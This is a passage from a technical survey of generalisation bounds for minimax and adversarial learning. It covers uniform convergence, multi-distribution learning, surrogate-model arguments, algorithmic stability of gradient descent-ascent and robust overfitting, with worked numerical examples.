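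If w has an excess of at least 2ε, the sample average of b(w;z) falls below ε with probability at most e^(−cεn), for some constant c. A grid that covers all the models has about (1/ε)^d points, so the union bound requires n to be about d ln(1/ε)/ε. The sample average of g(z) is a single random vector that doesn't depend on w. Its length is about 1/√n in any dimension, so it adds only about 1/ε² to the required n.

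### The adversary's two best responses

Most games in machine learning are not convex in w, so finding the best model is generally intractable. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bounds of Nonconvex-(Strongly)-Concave Stochastic Minimax Optimization*, instead measure a model by the gradient of r(w). If the gradient is zero, no small step reduces the worst-case risk to first order. This is what optimisers can realistically achieve, though it doesn't guarantee a good model.

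The gradient of r(w) is at most as long as the gradient of r_S(w) plus the difference between the two. The optimiser controls the first part, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues bound the second for all models at once. They assume that the players' choices lie in bounded convex sets, that the loss has bounded gradients, and that these gradients change by at most L per unit of distance. They also assume that the loss is strongly concave in θ, which means that it curves downwards by at least some μ > 0 in every direction. With κ = L/μ, the largest difference is on average of order

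κ √(d/n)

up to logarithms, where d counts only the learner's parameters.

The proof needs a step that ordinary minimisation does not, because the gradients of r(w) and r_S(w) differ in both the data and the adversary's choice, even for a fixed w. Let θ_w be the adversary's best response to w on fresh data and θ̂_w its best response on the sample. The gradient of r(w) is the gradient of r(w,θ) with respect to w at θ = θ_w, and the gradient of r_S(w) is the gradient of r_S(w,θ) with respect to w at θ = θ̂_w.

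The gradient error has two parts. Replacing fresh data with the sample while keeping θ_w fixed changes the gradient by an ordinary sampling error of order 1/√n. Replacing θ_w with θ̂_w on the sample then changes it by at most L times the distance between them. By strong concavity, this distance is at most 1/μ times the sampling error in the adversary's own gradient, which is also of order 1/√n. The second change is therefore of order κ/√n, where κ = L/μ, and using a grid to extend the bound to all models multiplies it by √d.

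For example, let the loss be θ(w + z) − μθ²/2, where z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best response is w/μ on fresh data and (w + z̄)/μ on the sample, where z̄ is the sample average of z. These are also the gradients of r and r_S, so the gradient error is z̄/μ. With 10,000 data points, z̄ is typically about 0.01 in size, so the error is about 0.01 if μ = 1 and about 1 if μ = 0.01.

If the loss is concave in θ without being strongly concave, the adversary may have many best responses that lie far apart. Zhang, Hu and colleagues then subtract a small multiple of the squared length of θ, which makes the best response unique, and choose the multiple so that this barely changes the game. They also replace r(w) with a smoothed version, since r(w) may have kinks. The rate becomes

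(d/n)^(1/4)

so halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four. With d = 1,000, κ = 10 and an error of 0.01, the strongly concave case takes about a billion data points and the concave case about 100 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Uniform convergence bounds are upper bounds, so they don't show that games need as much data as the bounds require. They are useful because they hold for any training algorithm, including ones too complicated to analyse individually.

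### Learning once and testing everywhere

Fixing the sample in advance also wastes data. In the earlier example of fifty hospitals, each hospital supplied the same number of scans. With k hospitals and a class of VC dimension V, uniform convergence at each hospital separately takes about kV/ε² scans in total. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*, note that in the worst case this many scans are needed when the data are collected in advance.

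A learner that can choose where to collect the next scan can do much better, because finding a good model for one hospital takes about V/ε² scans, while measuring the error of a given model takes only about 1/ε². If the learner could find a model once and then test it at all k hospitals, it would need about (V + k)/ε² scans.

*Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) achieves this up to logarithmic factors, matching an earlier lower bound. For V = 100, k = 50 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, the fixed sample needs 2,000,000 scans and the adaptive one needs 60,000. A single hospital would need 40,000, so with adaptive sampling the other 49 add only 20,000.

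The algorithm lets the two players play repeatedly against each other:

1. The adversary starts with equal weights on all the hospitals.

2. The learner finds a model with a low error on the weighted mixture of hospitals, using ordinary empirical risk minimisation.

3. The adversary tests this model on a few fresh scans from each hospital and multiplies each hospital's weight by a factor that grows with its error. This rule is called Hedge.

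4. After T rounds of steps 2 and 3, the learner keeps all T models and picks one at random for each new patient.

The best model w₀ has an error of at most r(w₀) at every hospital, and therefore on every mixture. So if the learner is within α of the best model on each mixture, its error there is at most r(w₀) + α. Hedge guarantees that the average error over the T rounds at any single hospital exceeds the average error on the mixtures by at most √(ln k / 2T), apart from the error in the tests. The random model's error at the worst hospital is therefore at most

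r(w₀) + α + √( ln k / 2T )

For fifty hospitals, the last term falls to 0.025 after about 3,100 rounds.

Awasthi and colleagues found that drawing a new sample for the learner in each round takes about V/ε⁴ + k/ε² scans. In the example that is 16 million, eight times as many as a fixed sample needs. An earlier method, which builds a rough cover of the class at every hospital before the game starts, needs about (V + k)/ε² + kV/ε, or 160,000 scans.

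Zhang, Zhan and colleagues reuse the scans. They collect more from a hospital only when its weight rises well above its previous high, so the total number of scans depends on the sum of the hospitals' highest weights. If the adversary put all its weight on each hospital in turn, this sum would be 50 and the saving would disappear. The main part of their proof shows that the sum grows only logarithmically under Hedge.

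The proof has to use how this particular adversary behaves, because Awasthi and colleagues showed that a learner that sees hospitals in a fixed sequence can again need about kV/ε² scans, even if one classifier is best at every hospital.

The saving also depends on choosing at random among the T models, because each can be bad at some hospital even when their average is good at all of them. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues prove that some problems again require about kV/ε² scans if the learner must return one fixed model from the class, so the saving is available only to improper learners.

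### How many times the learner must go back for data

Adaptive sampling can be slow in practice because the learner has to wait for each batch of scans before requesting the next. In *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) ask how many batches are necessary.

Their sharpest results are for the realisable setting, where the class contains a perfect model. Fixed sampling then needs about kV/ε scans, four batches need about (V√k + k)/ε, and about log k batches are enough to reduce the total to (V + k)/ε. In the running example, a fixed sample needs 100,000 scans, four batches need 15,000 and full adaptivity needs 3,000. The algorithm resembles boosting and returns a majority vote, but it gives more weight to hospitals where the latest model does badly, rather than to individual scans.

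A simplified version of their lower bound shows why a few batches help so much. Suppose there are 100 hospitals, and learning one takes 1,000 scans, learning ten others takes 100 each and learning the remaining 89 takes 10 each. Nobody knows which is which, and scans from one hospital don't help with another.

With three batches, the learner can take 10 scans from every hospital, then 100 from each of the eleven it hasn't yet learned, then 1,000 from the last one, for a total of 3,100. With two batches, it has to skip a step. It could take 10 scans from every hospital and then 1,000 from each of the eleven, for a total of 12,000, or 100 from every hospital and then 1,000 from the last one, for a total of 11,000. With one batch, it has to take 1,000 scans from every hospital, for a total of 100,000.

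In the agnostic setting, Haghtalab and colleagues reach the optimal sample size of (V + k)/ε² with about √k batches, up to logarithms. The algorithm of Zhang, Zhan and colleagues takes on the order of ln k/ε² batches. For fifty hospitals and ε = 0.05, that is roughly 1,600 batches, compared with 7 for the first algorithm. Haghtalab and colleagues also give evidence that using far fewer than √k batches would require a new approach. Their lower bound applies to an abstract optimisation problem that most existing algorithms solve, so it doesn't rule out a different kind of algorithm that uses fewer.

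### Noisy labels and overlapping groups

In a realistic case between these two settings, the hospitals share one best classifier, but some of their labels are wrong at random. If each label is wrong with probability at most η, where η is a constant below one half, learning from a single hospital still takes only about V/ε scans. One might therefore hope to learn from k hospitals with (V + k)/ε scans.

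Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, prove that this is impossible, even if the learner may return a different classifier for each hospital. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, the number of scans must be at least of order

V/ε + k × min( 1/ε², V/ε )

The obstacle is testing the classifiers. With perfect labels, 59 scans give a 95% chance of catching a classifier that errs on 5% of scans, because a single error is enough to reject it. With a quarter of the labels wrong, even a perfect classifier appears to err on 25% of scans, so a test must distinguish an error rate of 25% from one of 25% + ε. For ε = 0.05, it takes about 860 scans to keep the chance of each kind of mistake at 5%. Hanashiro and colleagues show that no method avoids the factor 1/ε² except learning each hospital's classifier separately, which takes fewer scans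 when V is below 1/ε.

The settings compare as follows for V = 100, k = 50 and ε = 0.05, again without constants and logarithms:

| Setting | Sampling | Scans |
|---|---|---|
| Some model makes no errors | Fixed | 100,000 |
| Some model makes no errors | Adaptive | 3,000 |
| A quarter of labels wrong, one classifier per hospital | Adaptive | 22,000 |
| No assumption, one random model for all | Fixed | 2,000,000 |
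| No assumption, one random model for all | Adaptive | 60,000 |

The third row is for a learner that knows the noise level. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that a learner needs a further k√V/ε scans, or 10,000 here, if the noise varies and the learner must come within ε of the unknown lowest possible error at each hospital.

Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, studies a different problem, in which all patients come from one distribution. The groups are overlapping subsets, possibly infinitely many, such as older patients or patients of one clinic. The learner must do nearly as well on each group as the best model for that group, rather than as well as a single model that must serve every group. It also cannot choose where to sample.

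The difficulty is partly computational, since the learner can't list all the groups and models. Okoroafor's algorithm uses only an oracle that finds the best pair of group and model for any weighted dataset. It needs about (V_G + V)/ε² samples, where V_G is the VC dimension of the class of groups. Okoroafor proves that, under mild conditions, no learner can do better, even with unlimited computation. Earlier oracle-based methods needed about 1/ε³ samples.

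The guarantee weights each group's excess risk by the group's probability. With V_G = 10, V = 100 and ε = 0.05, about 44,000 samples are enough, but a group that contains 10% of patients could then have an excess risk of 0.5. Reducing that to 0.05 would take 4.4 million samples.

### A good classifier with a useless bound

One way to reduce the excess data requirement is to apply uniform convergence only to the models that the training algorithm returns. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed a linear classifier for which even this gives a useless bound. As before, their example is a game in which the adversary has only one choice.

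Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates. The label y is 1 or −1, and the signal is 2yu for a fixed vector u of length 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The noise is Gaussian with variance 32/D in each coordinate, so its squared length is about 32. The classifier starts with its weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1. Its weights on the signal are then 2nu, and its weights on the noise are the sum of y_i times the noise in x_i over the training examples.

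Take n = 1,000 and D = 1,024,000, and multiply each score by the label, so that a positive result means a correct prediction.

- On a fresh input, the signal contributes 4 and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 1. The error rate is about 0.00003.

- On a training input, the noise contributes about 32 more, because the weights contain a copy of that same noise. The score is about 36, and the training error is zero.

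- If we reverse the sign of the noise in a training input, the score is about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier is wrong.

Let S′ be the training sample S with all its noise reversed. The classifier trained on S gets every example in S′ wrong, but S′ is exactly as likely to arise as S because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

A uniform convergence bound may fail on a small share of the possible samples, say 5%, but these must be the same samples for every model. With probability at least 90%, neither S nor S′ is among them. The class must then contain the classifier trained on S, and the bound must hold for that classifier on S′, where its empirical error is 1 and its true error is 0.00003. The bound is therefore at least 0.9999, although every model in the class has a true error close to 0. It is this loose because it must cover the classifier trained on S when evaluated on S′, even though the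 algorithm would have returned a different classifier if it had trained on S′.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network got all of these points wrong, although its test error was small and kept falling with more data.

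They also measured several existing bounds for five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew like n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the error would fall by a factor of 3.3 and the bounds would rise by a factor of 6.6. The bounds grew because the size of the weights grew with the sample. This problem was worst for very small training batches and eased with larger ones.

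The result applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit how far the empirical risk can be from the true risk in either direction. On S′ the empirical risk is higher than the true risk, which is harmless when the goal is an upper limit on the true risk. A one-sided bound for this class would be tiny, since every model in it has a true risk near zero, but proving it this way requires knowing the true risk first. Nagarajan and Kolter note that the standard tools are two-sided and hard to make one-sided. Rademacher complexity, for example, bounds both directions at once. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

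### Replacing the model with a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can still do part of the work. They compare the learned model ŵ with a surrogate q, which may also depend on the data, and split the expected gap into three parts:

E[ r(ŵ) − r_S(ŵ) ] = E[ r(ŵ) − r(q) ] + E[ r(q) − r_S(q) ] + E[ r_S(q) − r_S(ŵ) ]

The aim is to choose q from a class where uniform convergence holds and therefore bounds the middle term. The other two terms need separate arguments.

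In the example above, q could be the classifier with its noise weights set to zero. It makes no errors on the sample or on fresh data, and it belongs to a class with few parameters. The remaining difference, r(ŵ) − r(q), is the 0.00003 that the noise weights add, and a direct calculation bounds it. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this classifier and objected that a bound for it does not fully explain why the original one generalises. The objection is fair, because uniform convergence can't bound the difference between the two classifiers, so the direct calculation is still needed.

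Negrea and colleagues use a more general method for a variant of this example. They keep some of the information in the training data, resample the rest and retrain, which gives a random surrogate model. The surrogate fits the original sample less well, but discarding only a few bits of information is enough for uniform convergence to hold.

Their other example is linear regression with more parameters than data points, where the learner picks the shortest weight vector that fits the noisy labels exactly. Suppose the noise has variance 0.25. The training error is zero, and under certain conditions on the inputs the test error approaches 0.25, the lowest possible value. Negrea and colleagues prove that any class containing the learned models with probability above 2/3 has uniform deviations above 0.375 for arbitrarily large samples.

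The surrogate is fit to the same inputs with noiseless labels. Its error is about 0.25 on both the noisy sample and fresh data, so the middle term is close to zero. The first term also vanishes as the sample grows, so the last term accounts for the whole gap of 0.25. The original version of the theorem claimed to hold under slightly weaker conditions on the inputs than earlier work, but its proof contained an error, and the corrected version uses the earlier conditions.

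The split doesn't produce a surrogate by itself. Negrea and colleagues could find one in both examples because they knew which part of the learned model came from noise. Nobody has a comparable description of that part for a trained neural network.

### Bounds that tighten near the best model

Another way to reduce the waste is to let the bound vary from model to model. Zhu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Towards Sharper Risk Bounds for Minimax Problems*, do this for the gradients that Zhang, Hu and colleagues studied, also with a strongly concave adversary. At the best model w₀, the difference between the gradients of r and r_S is a sampling error for one fixed model, so it has size about 1/√n with no factor for the dimension. Moving away from w₀ changes this difference gradually. Their bound for every model w is, up to logarithms, the error at w₀ plus

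C L (1 + κ)² × max( |w − w₀|, 1/n ) × ( √(d/n) + d/n )

where C is a constant and |w − w₀| is the distance from the best model.

The dimension now matters only in proportion to the distance from the best model. With 10,000 parameters and a million data points, √(d/n) is 0.1. The extra term is then about 0.1 times the constants at distance 1, much as in the uniform bound, and about 0.001 times the constants at distance 0.01, the same order as the error at w₀.

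The dimension disappears from the rate if r also satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared length of the gradient of r at w to be at least 2m times the excess risk of w, for some m > 0. A small gradient then guarantees a small excess risk. It also guarantees that w is close to a best model, within a distance of the length of the gradient divided by m. We can therefore replace the distance in the bound with the length of the gradient divided by m. If n is large enough, the extra term is at most half the length of the gradient, so we can move it to the other side of the inequality. The length of the gradient of r is then at most about twice the length of the gradient on the sample plus twice the error at w₀.

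The excess risk is at most the squared gradient divided by 2m, so once the optimiser has converged, it is of order 1/n instead of 1/√n. If the best model also has a worst-case risk close to zero, the error at w₀ is also nearly zero, and Zhu and colleagues obtain a rate of 1/n². For 10,000 data points, ignoring constants, 1/n is 0.0001 and 1/n² is 0.00000001.

The dimension still determines when the fast rate begins. In the argument above, n must be at least of order d(1 + κ)⁴(L/m)². With κ = 10, the factor (1 + κ)⁴ is 14,641, so a model with 1,000 parameters would need about 15 million data points even if the other constants were 1. The fast rates are therefore compatible with the lower bounds for convex problems, since Burla and Livni's example has six times as many parameters as data points.

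The assumptions also exclude many of the games in the earlier sections. When the adversary spreads weights over hospitals, the objective is linear in the weights, so it is not strongly concave unless we subtract a penalty such as the sum of the squared weights. When the classifier or the critic is a neural network, the loss is usually not even concave in the adversary's choice.

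## Do bounds tied to the training algorithm do better?

Uniform convergence bounds the generalisation gap for every model in a class, although training returns only one. Bounds based on algorithmic stability depend instead on how much the training algorithm's output changes when one data point is replaced. If the change is small, this limits the generalisation gap whatever the size of the class. In convex games, stability bounds remove the dependence on the number of parameters, but they are much weaker for neural networks.

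### From stability to the gap

Let (w_S, θ_S) be the pair that a training algorithm returns on a sample S. The algorithm is ε-stable if replacing any one data point changes each player's output by at most ε, on average over the algorithm's random choices.

The basic theorem concerns a single learner whose loss has slope at most L in w. Let z_i′ be a fresh data point, and let S^(i) be the sample S with z_i replaced by z_i′.

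1. The point z_i′ played no part in training w_S, so f(w_S;z_i′) has the same average as r(w_S).

2. The model w_S relates to z_i exactly as the model trained on S^(i) relates to z_i′. The loss of w_S at z_i therefore has the same average as the loss of the other model at z_i′.

3. The average gap is therefore the average difference between the losses of two models at the same point z_i′. The models are at most ε apart on average, so

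   E[ r(w_S) − r_S(w_S) ] ≤ Lε

Suppose each z is a number between 0 and 1, the loss is (w − z)²/2 and the learner returns the sample mean. Replacing one point moves the mean by at most 1/n, and the loss has slope at most 1, so the average gap is at most 1/n. The average gap is exactly the variance of z divided by n, which is at most 1/(4n).

The theorem also covers a per-example adversary. Ozdaglar and colleagues show that the attacked loss f_max is no steeper in w than the original loss, so the bound is still Lε.

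### Adding McDiarmid's inequality

The theorem bounds an average over samples. To get a bound that holds with high probability, suppose that replacing one data point changes f(w_S,θ;z) by at most β for every θ and z, whatever random choices the algorithm makes. Then r(w_S) changes by at most β. The sample risk r_S(w_S) changes by at most β + 1/n, where the 1/n comes from the replaced point itself. McDiarmid's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap exceeds its mean by at most

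(2βn + 1) √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

This step works for a shared adversary too, because a maximum over θ changes no more than the losses inside it.

With 10,000 data points and 95% confidence, the deviation is 0.037 if β = 1/n. If β = 1/√n, it is about 2.5, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses a sharper argument for the pair (w_S, θ_S) that training returns. The resulting deviation is of order β ln n ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n), or about 0.29 for β = 1/√n if we ignore constants.

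### The adversary's response must be stable too

The average gap is harder to bound when the adversary is shared. Let θ(w) be the best response to w on fresh data. By the first step in the proof of the standard guarantee,

r(w_S) − r_S(w_S) ≤ r(w_S, θ(w_S)) − r_S(w_S, θ(w_S))

The three-step proof applies to the right-hand side if we treat θ(w_S) as part of the algorithm's output. The proof then requires that replacing a data point changes both the model and the best response to it only slightly.

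Farnia and Ozdaglar state a theorem without this second requirement, in which the average gap is at most ε if the model's loss is stable to within ε for every θ and z. Lei and colleagues object that the proof treats r_S(w_S) as an average of separate maxima, one per data point, which is true only for a per-example adversary.

A small game confirms the objection. Let the loss be θ(w + z), where w and θ lie between −1 and 1 and z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If z̄ is the sample average of z, the worst-case expected loss is r(w) = |w| and the worst-case average loss on the sample is r_S(w) = |w + z̄|, so the learner picks w = −z̄. Replacing one data point changes the loss at any fixed θ and z by at most 2/n, or 0.0002 for 10,000 points. But the gap between r(w) and r_S(w) is |z̄|, which averages 0.008, or 40 times as much. The best response to w is θ = 1 when w is positive and θ = −1 when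 w is negative, so a tiny change in w can move it from one end of its range to the other.

Subtracting θ²/2 from the loss removes the jump. The best response becomes θ = w, and the average gap falls to 1/(2n), or 0.00005. More generally, suppose the adversary's objective is strongly concave with curvature μ, and the gradients of the loss change by at most ℓ per unit of distance. The best response then moves at most κ = ℓ/μ times as far as the model. Lei and colleagues prove that the average gap is at most L(1 + κ)ε in this case.

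If the objective is concave but not strongly concave, we can evaluate the model against a slightly weaker adversary whose response changes less as w changes. Let θ_λ maximise r(w,θ) − (λ/2)‖θ‖², and let C be the population capacity, the largest distance over all w from 0 to the closest best response.

- The penalty costs the adversary at most λC²/2.
- The response θ_λ moves at most ℓ/λ times as far as the model.

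The average gap is therefore at most λC²/2 + L(1 + ℓ/λ)ε, and the best λ gives

C √(2Lℓε) + Lε

Ozdaglar and colleagues prove a bound of the same form with 2C√(Lℓε) as the first term. If L, ℓ and C are all 1 and ε = 0.0001, this term is 0.020, compared with 0.0011 for a strongly concave game with κ = 10. The √ε rate is unavoidable, because in the game with loss θ(w + z), ε is 2/n and the gap is about 0.8/√n. Ozdaglar and colleagues get the same rate for some non-concave objectives by assuming that the adversary has a procedure for finding nearly best responses that change gradually with w.

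### The weak and strong primal-dual gaps

When training returns a pair (ŵ,θ̂), we can measure how much both players together could gain by switching. There are two versions of this measure:

strong gap = E [ max over θ of r(ŵ,θ) − min over w of r(w,θ̂) ]

weak gap = max over θ of E r(ŵ,θ) − min over w of E r(w,θ̂)

The expectations are over the sample and the algorithm's random choices. In the strong gap, the adversary's choice of θ can depend on the trained model, whereas in the weak gap it must choose one θ before the sample is drawn, so the weak gap is never larger.

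The strong gap is an upper bound on the average excess worst-case risk, because min over w of r(w,θ̂) can't exceed the smallest worst-case risk. The weak gap isn't guaranteed to be one. For example, in the game with loss θ(w + z), the pair (−z̄, 0) is an exact equilibrium on the sample. The learned w averages zero, so no θ fixed in advance raises the average risk, and the weak gap is zero, but the strong gap is 0.08 for 100 data points. The strong gap is the relevant one if attackers can study a classifier after its release.

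The weak gap is easier to bound because its θ doesn't depend on the sample, so the three-step proof needs no condition on the best response. Lei and colleagues observe that Farnia and Ozdaglar's stability results actually bound the weak gap.

The weak gap is enough for some purposes. In *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Saddle Point Problems*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2020) study an agent that learns a policy from recorded transitions between states. They write the problem as a game and solve it on the sample with small penalties added. The data needed for a near-optimal policy grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, the best possible dependence. They note that analysing the strong gap instead would give a looser result.

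### Solving the sample game exactly

Zhang, Hong and colleagues also bound both gaps for the exact saddle point of the sample game, assuming the loss is strongly convex in w and strongly concave in θ. Replacing one data point changes the average gradient by at most 2L/n for each player. Because the loss has curvature μ, the saddle point then moves by a distance of order at most L/(μn).

Their bounds on both gaps shrink like 1/n, whatever the dimension, though the bound on the strong gap also requires smooth gradients. For example, if the slope is 1, the curvature is 0.1 for both players and n = 10,000, the weak gap is at most 0.0057. If each player's gradient also changes by at most 1 per unit of the other player's movement, the strong gap is at most 0.057. They point out that combining stability with McDiarmid's inequality would give a rate of only about 1/√n.

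If the objective has no curvature, adding the penalty (α/2)|w|² − (α/2)|θ|² supplies it and makes the saddle point stable to within L/(αn). This instability contributes about L²/(αn) to the weak gap. The penalty also changes the objective by about αD², where D is the diameter of the players' sets. Choosing α = L/(D√n) balances the two errors and gives a weak gap of order LD/√n.

These results hold on average over samples. If we want a failure probability of only 0.001, Markov's inequality multiplies the strong bound by 1,000. Pirau (2023), in *Fast convergence of sample-average approximation for saddle-point problems*, proves a strong gap of order

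( d + ln(1/δ) ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The dimension d is missing from the rate in the abstract but is part of the theorem. The theorem also requires the interaction between the players to be weaker than the curvature, and the proof has a constant above 10,000 in front of d. It therefore establishes a rate but gives no useful number for ordinary sample sizes.

### Gradient descent-ascent

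Training algorithms rarely find exact saddle points. In stochastic gradient descent-ascent, each step draws one data point, moves w downhill by a small multiple η of the gradient, and moves θ uphill at the same time.

To measure the training algorithm's stability, we run it with the same random draws on two samples of n points that differ in one point. Only about one step in n uses the point that differs. In smooth convex problems with one player, and with small enough steps, the other steps never push the two runs further apart, but in a game they can. For the loss wθ, each simultaneous step of size η rotates (w,θ) around the origin and multiplies the distance between the runs by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.02, the distance grows by a factor of about 20 over 15,000 steps.

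Farnia and Ozdaglar therefore get a bound for convex-concave games that grows exponentially with the number of steps, and they show that the generalisation gap itself grows this way for the loss w·(z − θ). In their experiment with 1,000 data points in 50 dimensions and η = 0.02, the gap grew exponentially for about 15,000 steps. The players then reached the boundaries of their feasible sets, and the gap oscillated with an amplitude of 6.2.

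The proximal point method avoids this. At each step it solves the sample game exactly, with an added penalty for moving far from the current pair. The method's gap stayed below 0.5 in the same experiment, and Farnia and Ozdaglar's bound for it grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The drawback is having to solve a game at every step.

Lei and colleagues show that ordinary descent-ascent also works if the steps are small enough. With T steps of size 1/√T, the total stretching in the example is at most 1.65-fold, however large T is. For smooth convex-concave games, the stability error is of order 1/√n + √T/n and the optimisation error of order 1/√T. With 10,000 data points, one pass over the data gives a stability error of about 0.02 and an optimisation error of about 0.01, ignoring constants. A hundred passes reduce the optimisation error to 0.001 but raise the stability error to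 about 0.11.

Their main results, compared with those for exact saddle points, are:

| Method | Loss | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact saddle point | Strongly convex, strongly concave, smooth | Strong gap | 1/n |
| Exact saddle point with penalty | Convex-concave | Weak gap | 1/√n |
| Descent-ascent, about n steps | Convex-concave, smooth | Weak gap | 1/√n |
| Descent-ascent, about n² steps | Convex-concave, with kinks | Weak gap | 1/√n |
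| Descent-ascent, about n steps | Convex, strongly concave, smooth | Excess worst-case risk | κ/√n |

None of these rates contains the number of parameters. Lei and colleagues also measured stability directly by training on two copies of a dataset that differed in one example. The distance between the two runs kept growing during training and was greater for larger step sizes, as the theory predicts.

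### Biased gradients and scattered data

Two papers from 2026 extend these results to less ideal versions of descent-ascent. Zeng and colleagues allow biased gradient estimates. In their first case, the algorithm can only query the loss value, as when an attacker probes a classifier without seeing its weights. It estimates each gradient by comparing the losses at points a tiny step forwards and backwards along K random directions.

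The estimate is biased for the gradient of the original loss but unbiased for the gradient of a slightly blurred loss, which is still convex-concave. This lets Zeng and colleagues reuse much of the standard stability argument. They obtain a weak gap of order 1/√n after about n steps if K is proportional to the number of parameters d. With d = 1,000, the main stability term would be about 16 times as large with one direction as with 1,000.

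Their second case is gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a threshold. They again reach 1/√n, but with a threshold that grows like √n times the typical gradient length. No gradient in a sample of n points can be more than √n times the root-mean-square length, so clipping hardly ever happens at that threshold. A lower threshold keeps training stable, but their bound on the optimisation error no longer shrinks.

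*Stability and Generalization for Decentralized Markov SGD* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies training on m machines with n data points each. Each machine averages its parameters with its neighbours' and picks its data points by a random walk instead of independently. The random walk does not worsen the stability bound, but imperfect averaging adds a term proportional to 1/(1 − λ), where λ is 0 for a fully connected network and close to 1 for a poorly connected one.

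With T = mn steps, their weak gap bound contains a term of order 1/((1 − λ) ln T). Going from 10,000 data points to 100 million only halves this term. The step size used to derive the bound makes the total step length grow with T, but their stability bound for smooth losses assumes this total stays below a fixed limit. It is unclear how to reconcile the two results.

### One adversary step or a hundred

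Instead of moving both players at once, an algorithm can let the adversary find its best response before every step of the learner. Farnia and Ozdaglar compare the two approaches for games that are strongly concave in θ but not convex in w, with step sizes c/t at step t. If both players use the same step size, the bounds grow with T roughly as

- T^a / n with a = 2cℓ/(2cℓ + 1) for simultaneous steps
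- T^b / n with b = (κ/2 + 1)cℓ/((κ/2 + 1)cℓ + 1) for full maximisation

For κ = 20 and cℓ = 0.5, a is 0.5 and b is 0.85. With 100,000 steps and 50,000 images, the bounds are about 0.006 for simultaneous training and 0.34 for full maximisation, ignoring constants. Under full maximisation, the adversary responds fully to every change in the model, and its response can be up to κ times as large as the change. With a single small step, it responds only partly. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that simultaneous training generalises better. The proof relies on the disputed theorem, and correcting that theorem would raise both bounds.

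Farnia and Ozdaglar tested the idea on GANs with four-layer networks, using 50,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and 160,000 celebrity faces from CelebA. The critic took either one step or 100 steps for each generator step, and both versions ran for 100,000 generator steps.

With one critic step, the training and test risks stayed close together on both datasets. With 100 critic steps, a considerable gap opened after about 30,000 generator steps and grew until about 60,000. The test risk then fluctuated, possibly because even that many steps were no longer enough for the critic to keep up.

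The experiment supports simultaneous training, but the critic with 100 steps also had a learning rate five times as high and received 100 times as many updates overall. It may simply have had more opportunity to memorise the training images. This would agree with Ozdaglar and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, where a critic that took more steps ended up with larger weights.

### Games that are not convex

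Stability can still give fast rates without convexity if following the loss's gradients leads the players to good solutions. Kang and Jang (2025), in *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization*, study how to estimate future rewards from recorded decisions, where the adversary removes the spurious penalty for randomness. They assume that the loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition for both players, so a small gradient guarantees a nearly optimal choice, and that the worst-case risk grows at least quadratically with distance from the best models.

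Kang and Jang track a quantity that combines the two players' shortfalls. Each step of descent-ascent shrinks it by a fraction proportional to the step size, apart from some noise, so when the algorithm is run on two similar samples, each run ends near the minimiser of its own sample game. These minimisers are about 1/n apart. The excess worst-case risk after T steps is of order 1/n + 1/T, with no need to stop early.

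Very wide neural networks satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition in a region around their starting weights, but a larger region requires a wider network. The result also assumes that training stays inside the region. If the adversary's class can't represent the function it needs, the estimated rewards have a further error that more data does not remove.

Lei and colleagues make similar assumptions for a version of descent-ascent in which the players take turns. Their rate for the excess worst-case risk lies between 1/√n and 1/n, depending on the step size and the smoothness of the loss.

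### Training too long against an attacker

In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter reported a pattern called robust overfitting. When they trained networks against per-example attacks for long enough, error on attacked training images kept falling, but error on attacked test images started to rise. Stopping early prevented much of this rise. A uniform convergence bound for a fixed class can't describe this pattern because the bound is the same at every stage of training, whereas stability bounds grow with the number of steps.

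Stability bounds may also explain why attacks make the problem worse. For one learner with a convex loss and step size η, Wang and colleagues list bounds of order ηT/n if the loss is smooth and η√T + ηT/n if it has kinks. The attacked loss usually has kinks even when the original loss is smooth. For example, an attack on a linear classifier subtracts a multiple of the sum of the absolute values of the weights from the margin, and this sum has a kink wherever a weight is zero.

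With 50,000 images and 100 passes over the data, T/n is 100 and √T is about 2,200. The kinks therefore make the bound about 23 times as large. For a fixed number of steps, the extra √T term doesn't shrink with more data.

This explanation is incomplete because the bounds assume convexity, which neural networks lack, and because a rising upper bound doesn't prove that the true gap rises. The bounds also don't predict when test error will start to increase. The gap persists, and Hanneke and Shaeiri were still proposing ways to narrow it in September 2026.

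### When stability bounds say nothing

An algorithm that ignores the data is perfectly stable and learns nothing, so a stability bound is useful only alongside a bound on the optimisation error. In convex games both bounds can be small, but in neural network training lowering one often raises the other.

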